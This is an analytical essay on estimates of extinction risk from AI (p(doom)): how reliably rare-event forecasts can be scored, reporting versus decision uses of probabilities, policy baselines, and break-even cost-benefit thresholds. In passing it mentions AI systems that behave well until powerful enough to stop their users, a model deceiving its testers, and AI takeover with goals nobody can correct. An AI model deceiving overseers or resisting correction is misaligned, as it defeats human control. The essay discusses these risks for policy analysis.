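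Hickman makes a similar case for numbers as a means of communication. She reproduces an old exercise in which 23 NATO officers said what probability they attached to various phrases, and their answers varied widely. "Negligible", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use about the risk, has the same problem. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out in their essay that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times the figure they would call techno-optimist. Their remark shows an advantage of numbers over adjectives, because readers can work out from it that their own threshold is around 0.015%.

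Hickman illustrates the benefit with two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The difference between these changes shows that the two people had different expectations about the near future.

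The sceptic's figures can't all be right, however. A 1% chance of an attack that would leave the risk at one in a thousand already implies a total risk of at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times what the sceptic started with. This helps Hickman's case in one way, because nobody could have caught the inconsistency if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely". It also shows how easily very small probabilities go wrong, even in the hands of someone who works with forecasts for a living.

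Hickman also argues that giving numbers makes people accountable. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Its users' combined forecast was 34% a few days later and 70% by 11 February. Two days before that, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman thinks people could build up similar records on short-range AI questions, and that we should be slower to believe anyone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress. But the Metaculus users had news about troop movements, and they were forecasting an event that turned out to be quite likely. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such records can't show who is good at judging very unlikely events.

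### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer a long list of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. F is the better forecaster. How many questions would it take before F had a 95% chance of a better score?

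The number of questions F would need depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

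These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so their scores depend heavily on which questions each gets and how those turn out. On a typical question, luck moves a logarithmic score by about 0.5, while F's average lead is only 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor worked in orders of magnitude and left out the constants. With the constants, F and G would each have to answer about two billion questions under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score.

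Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, which makes the comparison far easier. Write ε for the lowest forecast G will give, here 0.01. Whenever p is above ε, F and G give the same answer and get the same score, so their luck cancels exactly. When p is below ε, F gains a little on G if the event doesn't happen and loses more if it does. Under the logarithmic score, the gain is about ε − p and the loss is ln(ε/p). The loss has probability p. Averaged over the whole list of questions, F's lead per question is

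∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4.

The variance of the lead, which measures how far luck can move it, comes almost entirely from the rare losses:

∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4.

After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which happens when

N = (2 × 1.645 / ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε².

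For a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions. The same steps for the Brier score give an average lead of ε³/3 and a variance of ε⁴/3, so N is about 8.1/ε², or 81,000 questions. About 10⁵ questions are therefore enough with either score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is a thousand times as large for the logarithmic score and ten million times as large for the Brier score.

Most of those 10⁵ questions are wasted, because F and G disagree on only one in a hundred. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, they would need about 1,080 questions under the logarithmic score and 810 under the Brier score.

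The calculation assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve. That is slightly too generous when only about five of the 1,080 rare events will happen, and correcting for it raises the two figures to roughly 1,400 and 1,000. F will probably be ahead after only a few rare questions, because none of the events will have happened yet. But a forecaster who said 0% every time would then be ahead of F, so an early lead is not evidence of skill.

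The required number of questions grows quickly as the floor falls. These are the figures for the logarithmic score, from the bell-curve formula:

| G's lowest forecast | Questions of every probability | Only questions below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 11 million | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 billion | 110,000 |
| One in a million | 11 trillion | 11 million |

Each tenfold drop in the floor multiplies the number by 100, or by ten if all the questions are below the floor. If the forecasters answered different questions, the same drop would multiply the number by 10,000 under the logarithmic score and by a million under the Brier score.

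Large overestimates are easier to detect than the table suggests. Suppose G assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If G were right, there would be only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none happened. So 300 non-events are decent evidence that G's forecasts are too high, although they can't show whether the true figure is one in 10,000 or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a tendency to overestimate such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

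Earthquake researchers make comparisons of this kind. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) scores rival forecasts on the same thousands of bins, each with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake. It recommends checking beforehand whether the expected amount of data is enough for a scoring rule to distinguish between the forecasts.

The derivation shows that organisers could find out who is better at judging a kind of rare event that they can ask about a thousand times, but it doesn't show that this skill would carry over to extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe this forecast, even if the forecaster had also made a thousand correct forecasts about earthquakes. The lack of a reference class is therefore as much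 of a problem for judging forecasters as it is for making forecasts.

Real records are also much shorter than the thought experiment requires. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change on those questions, partly because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Research in statistics also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's broader doubt about scoring rules. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) examines forecasts of a quantity, such as the size of a flood. It concludes that "proper" scores, which reward people for reporting what they believe, are a poor way to judge whether a forecast gets the most extreme values right.

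### Whether the estimates are too high

If nobody can check the estimates, a shared bias could persist indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a bias probably exists and makes the estimates too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief can easily lead them to think AI could end it. Among people who work on AI safety, stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Many keen forecasters belong to the effective altruism movement, which was already worried about AI.

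titotal adds a mistake that anyone could make. An imaginary friend, Ed, has to guess the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a major eruption in the next 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Ed thought he was being modest, but he gave a figure 700 times too high. If people feel that ignorance obliges them to say at least a few per cent, they will overestimate almost every rare event.

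Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should protect their score by reporting the higher end of their range. That incentive depends on the rule. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the opposite complaint about the Brier score, which barely penalizes forecasters for giving tiny probabilities to events that are merely unlikely.

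The argument is weak even for the logarithmic score. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That average is the probability their beliefs imply and the right figure for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

The tournament's forecasters erred in the opposite direction on AI progress, underestimating it. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it reached in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who trusts extinction estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters', on the grounds that experts in a field tend to forecast worse. These errors undermine that advice, although errors about progress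 don't refute a claim about extinction estimates.

Combining many people's forecasts can't be relied on to remove a bias they share, because averaging only cancels mistakes that differ from person to person. Combining did help on the tournament's short-range questions, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that later forecasters will adjust toward the tournament's published medians, so that estimates converge without new evidence.

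Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had answered in a survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates. The answers are probably similar because the models were trained on much the same text, including people's published estimates, rather than because models can estimate the risk more precisely than the people who build them.

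### Who has to justify what

The last part of the argument is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and change would harm the companies and researchers who use them. The government would have to justify that harm, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would not be enough unless the forecaster could give reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor spend little time on ways the estimates might be too low, because the people calling for restrictions rely on high numbers and so carry the burden of proof.

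This is a good objection to using a bare percentage as a justification. But unreliable estimates can't show that the risk is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, where it first appeared, that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Hickman asks how much they would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but as it stands it is a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class and no number.

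Alexander calls the general mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the inference that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that no one can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI and that we should go ahead with it anyway. Alexander's counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not find it reassuring that they had no idea what the ship was going to do.

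He also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That can't be a general rule, because a person who knew nothing would have to give 50% to extinction by 2050, 50% to extinction between 2050 and 2100, and 50% to extinction by 2100, although the third figure has to be the sum of the first two. Ignorance alone doesn't imply any particular number, high or low. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) distinguishes fields where accidents are rare, such as modern aviation after decades of engineering, from fields where accidents are the norm. Whether uncertainty about AI should be comforting depends on which kind of field AI is, which the two sides dispute.

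The conclusion that governments should not restrict AI therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable default when the people who take a risk are the ones who bear it, but it is less convincing here. If an AI system did threaten everyone, its developer would be exposing billions of people to a danger they had not agreed to. The developer would be relying on a belief that the system was safe, which is equally controversial and which a citizen could also reasonably reject.

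This objection does not defeat the demand for public reasons, which is more useful than the claim that the numbers are too unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report an average. They also accept that forecasts need less justification when a policy is cheap and not very restrictive. A minister could defend a duty to report dangerous incidents by saying that experts disagree and the government needs to know more, but to defend a ban on new models, the minister would have to explain why the worried experts are more likely to be right, and could not do that by citing a percentage.

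## Reports of belief and inputs to decisions

Someone who states a p(doom) can say that they were honestly answering an interviewer's question about what they believed, and never meant the number to justify a ban. Whether that is a good enough reason to publish a percentage depends on what we think the percentage is for. People who argue about p(doom) often treat it either as a report of belief or as an input to decisions.

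On what could be called the reporting view, a credence is an honest report of the speaker's state of mind. The speaker only has to be sincere and keep the number consistent with their other beliefs. Outsiders can learn from it how worried an insider is, two people can compare numbers to see whether they disagree, and anyone can describe new evidence by how much it changed their number.

On the decision view, a probability matters only if it helps someone choose. A person choosing between options a and b needs P(D | a) and P(D | b), the probabilities of doom under each option. A percentage that isn't tied to the options may express a sincere belief, but the person can't use it to decide between them.

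Geoffrey Hinton recently gave an estimate that works as a report of his belief but not as an input to decisions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes him telling the BBC that a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Listeners learned what Hinton thinks, but he also warned them not to treat the figure as a measurement.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the adviser

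Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought that accepting and rejecting hypotheses was an essential part of science, so he concluded that scientists have to make value judgements to do their job.

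One of Rudner's examples is close to the subject of this report. Before the first atomic bomb test, Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wanted to know how probable they had required this to be, why they had settled for that probability rather than a higher one, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

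Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and leave the decisions to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that a physician might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys.

Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose tests leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that the batch contains live virus, and that for a child, injecting a bad batch is 100,000 times as harmful as going without a good one, but for a monkey it is only 100 times as harmful. The physician should then use the batch only if the chance of live virus is below about 1 in 100,000, and the vet should use it if the chance is below about 1 in 100, so only the vet should go ahead. A scientist can help them both by reporting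 the 1 in 10,000 chance, because declaring the batch safe would mislead the physician and declaring it unsafe by the stricter standard would mislead the vet.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to announce that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. People can have a degree of belief without first accepting a theory about it, just as they can feel cold without accepting a hypothesis about their temperature. Jeffrey still considered Rudner's point one of the strongest objections to his own view, which depends on a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis. He admitted that no such theory was available and that his account did not closely resemble ordinary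 science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving the probability that they are true.

Suppose a minister asks a scientific adviser whether AI will cause human extinction. An adviser who answers "no" has decided, as Rudner described, that some level of risk is low enough to dismiss, but the minister can't tell what level. If it was 1%, the adviser has dismissed 80 million expected deaths on the minister's behalf.

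An adviser who follows Jeffrey tells the minister that the risk of extinction is 3% and lets the minister decide what policy that justifies. Leaving the value judgements to people whom voters can remove is a strong reason to give governments numbers. A 3% risk might justify a duty to report dangerous incidents but not a ban on new models, and no minister could work that out if the adviser said only that AI was "safe" or "dangerous".

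Even this adviser can't avoid value judgements completely. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An adviser whose own estimates vary between 1% and 10% could honestly say "about 3%", "possibly as high as 10%" or "unlikely". The adviser will have a fair idea of how the minister would react to each, so choosing between them partly means judging which mistake would be worse.

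Jeffrey's proposal also relies on the fact that nothing the physician or the vet decides can change whether the vaccine batch contains live virus, so one probability is enough for both of them. But the chance that AI kills everyone depends partly on what ministers do after hearing the estimate.

### Forecasts that already include the response

A reader's comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses an asteroid to illustrate the problem. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it and might well succeed. A forecaster who takes this into account will give a lower probability of impact. That doesn't make deflection unnecessary, because the probability is low only on the assumption that someone will do it.

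Suppose the asteroid has a 90% chance of hitting Earth if nobody intervenes and a 1% chance if governments launch a spacecraft to deflect it. A forecaster is 99% sure that they will launch. The overall probability of impact is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.9%.

That may be an excellent forecast. But if a finance minister reads it, decides that a risk below 2% doesn't justify the cost of a spacecraft and cancels the mission, the risk rises to 90%. The minister needed to know both the 90% risk without the mission and the 1% risk with it. The forecaster knew both, but averaged them using a guess about what the minister would do.

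A gloomy forecast can mislead in the same way. If the forecaster gives governments only a 5% chance of launching in time, the overall risk is about 86%, and a minister might think the situation hopeless even though a launch would still reduce the risk to 1%. A public forecast can also help bring about the behaviour it assumes. For example, a president who announces that rival countries will never slow down their AI work also signals to them that her own country probably won't.

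The overall figure is still the right one for people who can't affect the outcome. Someone deciding how much to save for old age can't launch a spacecraft, so they should use 1.9%. Similarly, an ordinary citizen can reasonably treat a p(doom) as a forecast about the world they will live in. It becomes more misleading as the listener's power over the outcome grows, and is most misleading for the heads of governments and AI companies.

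Many published estimates of extinction risk from AI are overall figures, which depend partly on what forecasters expect governments to do. The tournament held in 2022 asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 without specifying government policy, so each participant had to guess it. In the later study of sceptics and worried experts, three participants lowered their estimates because policymakers were becoming more concerned, so their figures also assumed some policy response.

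### Whether AI has a baseline without mitigation

It is easy to forecast an asteroid's path without including the human response, since astronomers can calculate where it will go if nobody deflects it. The reader who raised this example thought climate change was almost as simple, because a company has no reason to care about its own carbon emissions unless someone gives it one. We can therefore imagine a world with "no mitigation" fairly clearly.

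Such a world is much harder to imagine for AI. If we leave out human activity altogether, nobody builds AI and the risk is zero. We could instead imagine developers making their systems more and more capable without trying to control them, but real companies do try, because customers want systems that do what they are told and making systems controllable is an ordinary part of developing the product.

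Commercial pressure may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Customers will complain about a system that ignores their instructions today, but they have no way to complain about one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. Still, there is no clean line between safety work and product development, and a probability of doom "without mitigation" will depend on where the speaker draws it. A speaker could choose any of these baselines:

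| Baseline | What the speaker assumes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Developers make no effort to control their systems | No company would work this way |
| Present methods | Someone soon builds superintelligence using today's safety techniques | The techniques will probably change first |
| Present policy | Existing laws and company plans continue | The speaker must say which laws and plans |
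| Expected response | Governments and companies react as the speaker expects | The estimate already includes the listener's decision |

Probabilistic estimates of extinction risk from AI can be useful even without a baseline that assumes no mitigation. A minister deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know the risk if present policy continues and the risk if her country signs. Both scenarios could happen, whereas she doesn't need to know the risk in a world without any mitigation. Present policy is the best baseline for her because it is one of her options. Estimating how much the treaty would change the risk is a separate and harder problem, but she can at least ask the question clearly.

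Baselines also need dates. If a country starts requiring safety tests in March, estimates of the risk under "present policy" made in February and April are about different policies. Someone comparing them could easily mistake the effect of the new law for a change of mind about the technology.

### Independent and deferring estimates

An estimate can also incorporate other people's opinions. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% does, whereas his independent impression was over 50%. He should use the lower figure for his own decisions, because the opinions of other well-informed people are evidence. A government averaging many experts' views should ask for their independent figures, because otherwise it will count some opinions several times.

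Suppose three experts independently estimate the risk. Ann thinks it is 50%, and Ben and Cara each think it is 5%, so the average is 20%. Now suppose they speak in turn, and each moves halfway from their own view towards the average of what they have already heard. Ann says 50% and Ben says 27.5%. Cara has heard an average of 38.75%, so she says about 21.9%. The average of the stated figures is 33%. Ann's original view has 62.5% of the weight in that average, Ben's has about 21% and Cara's has about 17%.

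If Ann speaks last, Ben and Cara both say 5%, Ann says 27.5%, and the average is 12.5%. Their private opinions are the same as before, but the change in speaking order has reduced the group's estimate by more than half.

Experts on AI don't speak in a fixed order, but audiences hear some of them far more than others. A Nobel laureate's estimate can reach a large share of the people who later fill in a survey and affect many of their answers. If Ann, Ben and Cara had all heard each other equally and moved halfway to the group's average, that average would have stayed at 20%, but their range would have narrowed from 5–50% to 12.5–35%. An observer might then have thought that they had independently come close to agreeing.

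One way round the problem is to ask people what changed their minds, and by how much. For example, a pessimist might lower her estimate of the risk of extinction from 96% (odds of 24 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1) after reading about a new way to check what an AI system is planning. An optimist might raise his from 1% to 2% after reading about a model that deceived its testers. The pessimist's estimate is still far higher, even though her evidence cut the odds of extinction by a factor of eight and the optimist's roughly doubled them.

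A minister whose initial estimate was 10% could use both reports. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and she interprets them as the pessimist and the optimist did, she should divide her odds by eight for one and double them for the other, giving a probability of about 2.7%. Averaging the pessimist's 75% with the optimist's 2% would have given her 38.5%, mostly because the pessimist started with a high estimate.

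### Yudkowsky's question and Harford's list

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Cosmos Institute puts his p(doom) at roughly 95–100%, but he wants people to stop using the term. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people not to exchange invented arrival dates for advanced AI at parties. Just when they seemed to be listening, he says, they began exchanging p(doom)s, which he thinks serve the same psychological purpose.

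He suggests that people start with the decision and ask each other for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction". Two people who both have a p(doom) of 90% might give completely different answers, with one calling for a worldwide limit on the chips used to train AI and the other saying no policy would work. Their answers would show much more about what they expect to go wrong than the 90% does.

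But Yudkowsky's question also has gaps, because it doesn't specify who would adopt the policy and it treats prevention as all or nothing. Someone who thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 40% to 4% can't say whether it "would prevent extinction" without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is Rudner's problem again. The obvious fix is to ask how likely extinction would be under the treaty. The answer would again be a probability, but one conditional on a policy.

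Harford, an economist and columnist, writes that people often make forecasts just to make conversation, and may also want attention or a reputation. Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, had little success with methods based on Isaac Newton's physics but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford also retells a story about the court astrologer of Louis XI of France, who correctly predicted a lady's death. The king became suspicious and planned to execute the astrologer, but first asked him to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

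The astrologer's forecast is closely tied to a decision, since it implies that the king will die soon after killing the astrologer, but the astrologer made it up. This points to a weakness in the decision view, because an adviser who thinks only about how the minister will react has a reason to exaggerate. The reporting view offers some protection against this by requiring sincerity.

Even an accurate forecast made to help with a decision may not be enough. Harford describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully predicted world demand for computing power. Their total may have been exactly right, but they had not thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. A government that somehow knew its p(doom) of 10% was accurate could similarly spend its whole safety budget on the wrong danger.

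### Credentials and the listener

Cosmos Institute accuses people of switching between two views of their p(doom) when it suits them. It says that they call the number a rough guide to how they feel when someone challenges it, but multiply it by the value of everything extinction would destroy when they want to decide where money should go. Cosmos Institute thinks they should either treat the number as a rough guide and keep it out of such calculations, or hold it to the standards expected of a serious input to policy. Unlike bookmakers and insurers, who lose money when their odds are wrong, people face no penalty for a mistaken p(doom).

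Cosmos Institute adds that no outcome could prove such a number wrong. If AI goes well, someone with a p(doom) of 30% can point to the other 70%, and if it goes badly, they can say they warned us. This is also true of a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain.

Its further claim, that a statement which can't be wrong about the world tells us nothing about it, is mistaken. If a mechanic refuses to ride in a car she has just repaired, we learn about her state of mind and probably also about the car. How much we learn about the car depends on how much she knows about it.

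Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, doubts that experts know very much about this risk. Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, was responding to an estimate of "over 10%" from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. He argues that most people who hear a percentage from someone in that position will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He contrasts Hubinger's figure with predictions about COVID-19, for which epidemiologists could rely on past outbreaks and well-tested biology. He also points out that Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019.

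Hubinger's age is a weak objection, since even 40 years in computing would not give someone more experience of extinctions. But Gold is right about the audience, because a job title makes a guess sound like a finding. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but few readers would have understood from this that the number wasn't based on a calculation, and he could have told them so in one more sentence.

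Gold proposes that people at AI companies warn the public without giving numbers. Cosmos Institute describes how governments could manage without numbers too. They could fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, easily reversed measures, set thresholds for observable harm, and spend more only when projects reach agreed milestones. This is sensible advice for funding research but less useful for deciding whether to halt development, because if the worried experts are right, the first harm large enough to cross the threshold might be irreversible.

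Listeners add a further distortion when they turn a percentage back into a feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor use Lina Khan's 15% as an example of experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Similar numbers can even convey opposite messages. Khan offered 15% as a sign of optimism, while Hubinger's "over 10%" alarmed people around the world. Khan and Hubinger may have had different outcomes or deadlines in mind, but much of the contrast comes from the words around the numbers. Khan could have made clear how worried she was by naming the policies that a 15% risk led her to support.

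### Why people should state numbers anyway

If insiders took Gold's advice, Hubinger would write that AI poses "serious risks." Gold writes this too, and so would an economist who worries only about jobs. Readers could not tell from that phrase that one of the three thinks everyone alive has at least a one-in-ten chance of being killed within ten years. If employees of an AI company believe that about their own industry, the public has a strong interest in knowing it. Asking them directly for a number makes it harder for them to be vague, including those who seem cheerful at work and would not bring the subject up.

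An estimate of extinction risk can be very rough and still convey what someone believes. The difference between 10% and 15% hardly matters, but someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 90% have very different views of the risk, and they will probably disagree about policy too. A range such as 5% to 30% gives nearly as much information as a single figure, with less false precision.

A little more detail would make the same report much more useful for decisions. An adviser might say, "I put the risk of extinction by 2050 at about 10% if present policy continues and about 6% if the main AI powers sign the treaty. Both figures are my own judgement rather than a model's output, and I haven't adjusted them for what my colleagues think." The minister may still distrust both figures, but she knows which choice they refer to, how to combine them with other people's estimates and how little evidence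 supports them.

A minister who refuses to hear any numbers still has to judge how likely extinction is. If she leaves AI unrestricted to get its benefits, she is acting as though the risk is too small to justify restrictions, and restricting it implies that the risk is large enough. Rudner warned that scientists who refuse to think about their value judgements will still make them, but unconsciously and haphazardly. A minister who refuses to think about probabilities will judge them in much the same way.

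## When a probability settles a cost-benefit question

A minister can work out how high the risk of extinction would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Economists call this level the break-even probability. She then has to judge only whether the true risk is above or below it, so she may not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p of losing L. It lowers the probability by p × r, so it lowers the expected loss by p × r × L. The policy is worth adopting if

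p × r × L > C, which means p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability.

Valuing each of the 8.3 billion people alive at $1 million, well below the roughly $10 million that US agencies use for an American life, puts the loss from extinction at $8,300 trillion. If the probability of extinction is p, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth p × $830 trillion. A $1 trillion safety programme that did this would break even at a risk of 1/830, or about 0.12%. A $50 trillion slowdown of AI development with the same effect would break even at about 6%.

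The table compares these thresholds with some medians from earlier sections. Some of the medians also cover permanent disempowerment, which the table treats as being as bad as extinction.

| Whose median | Estimate | $1 trillion programme | $50 trillion slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | breaks even | doesn't pay |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | pays | doesn't pay |
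| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | pays | doesn't pay |
| AI researchers, general question | 5% | pays | narrowly doesn't pay |
| AI researchers, question about losing control | 10% | pays | pays |
| Concerned group, 2023 adversarial collaboration | 20% | pays | pays |

The medians of the two groups in the tournament, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight but support the same decision on both policies. The AI researchers' two medians, 5% and 10%, differ only by a factor of two, but that is enough to reverse the decision on the slowdown. For a government considering these two policies, it would therefore be more useful to know whether the risk is 5% or 10% than whether it is 0.38% or 3%.

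The thresholds move a long way with r and with the value placed on a life:

| Policy and value of a life | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, $1 million a life | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.024% |
| $1 trillion, $10 million a life | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.0024% |
| $50 trillion, $1 million a life | 60% | 6% | 1.2% |
| $50 trillion, $10 million a life | 6% | 0.6% | 0.12% |

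If each life is valued at $1 million, a slowdown that removed less than 0.6% of the extinction risk would cost more than it was worth, even if extinction were otherwise certain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to raise the risk. If a slowdown did that, it could not be justified by any probability of extinction, however high.

Only the product p × r matters, and it equals the number of percentage points a policy takes off the risk, so people can estimate that number directly without estimating p. The slowdown has to remove 0.6 points and the programme 0.012. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way about a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million expected lives. His figure is right if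 he means 0.1 percentage points. Removing 0.1% *of* a 10% risk would save only 830,000 expected lives.

Multiplying an average p by an average r can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a minister thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk is 20% and the slowdown would remove 1% of it. If it is easy, the risk is 2% and the slowdown would remove half of it. The slowdown would therefore remove 0.2 percentage points in the hard case and 1 point in the easy one, an average of 0.6, so its benefits would only roughly equal its costs. Multiplying her average risk of 11% by her average reduction of 25.5% gives 2.8 points instead, which makes the slowdown look clearly worthwhile.

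### How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

The calculation so far treats AI as a danger that costs money to reduce. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. It should continue for as long as

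δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% annual risk, the expected loss is 6% and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

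How long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never start, for either value of γ. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up".

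His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. With γ at 2, a future without AI, growing at 2% a year, is worth 325 years of today's consumption to each person. If AI raises growth to 10%, the future is worth 341.7 years. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Even infinite consumption would raise the value of the future to only 350 years and the acceptable risk to only 7.1%. If AI also halved death rates, the future would be worth 458 years and the acceptable risk would be 29%. Lower death rates make such a difference because extra years of life are the same good that extinction destroys, while extra consumption has diminishing returns. Two policymakers who agreed on the probability of extinction could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead, if one counted only the gains in consumption and the other also counted longer lives.

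In the simple model, society has no growth without AI. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding some growth without AI, and found that this weakened the case for accepting high levels of risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. They split p(doom) into the probabilities that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄):

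p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

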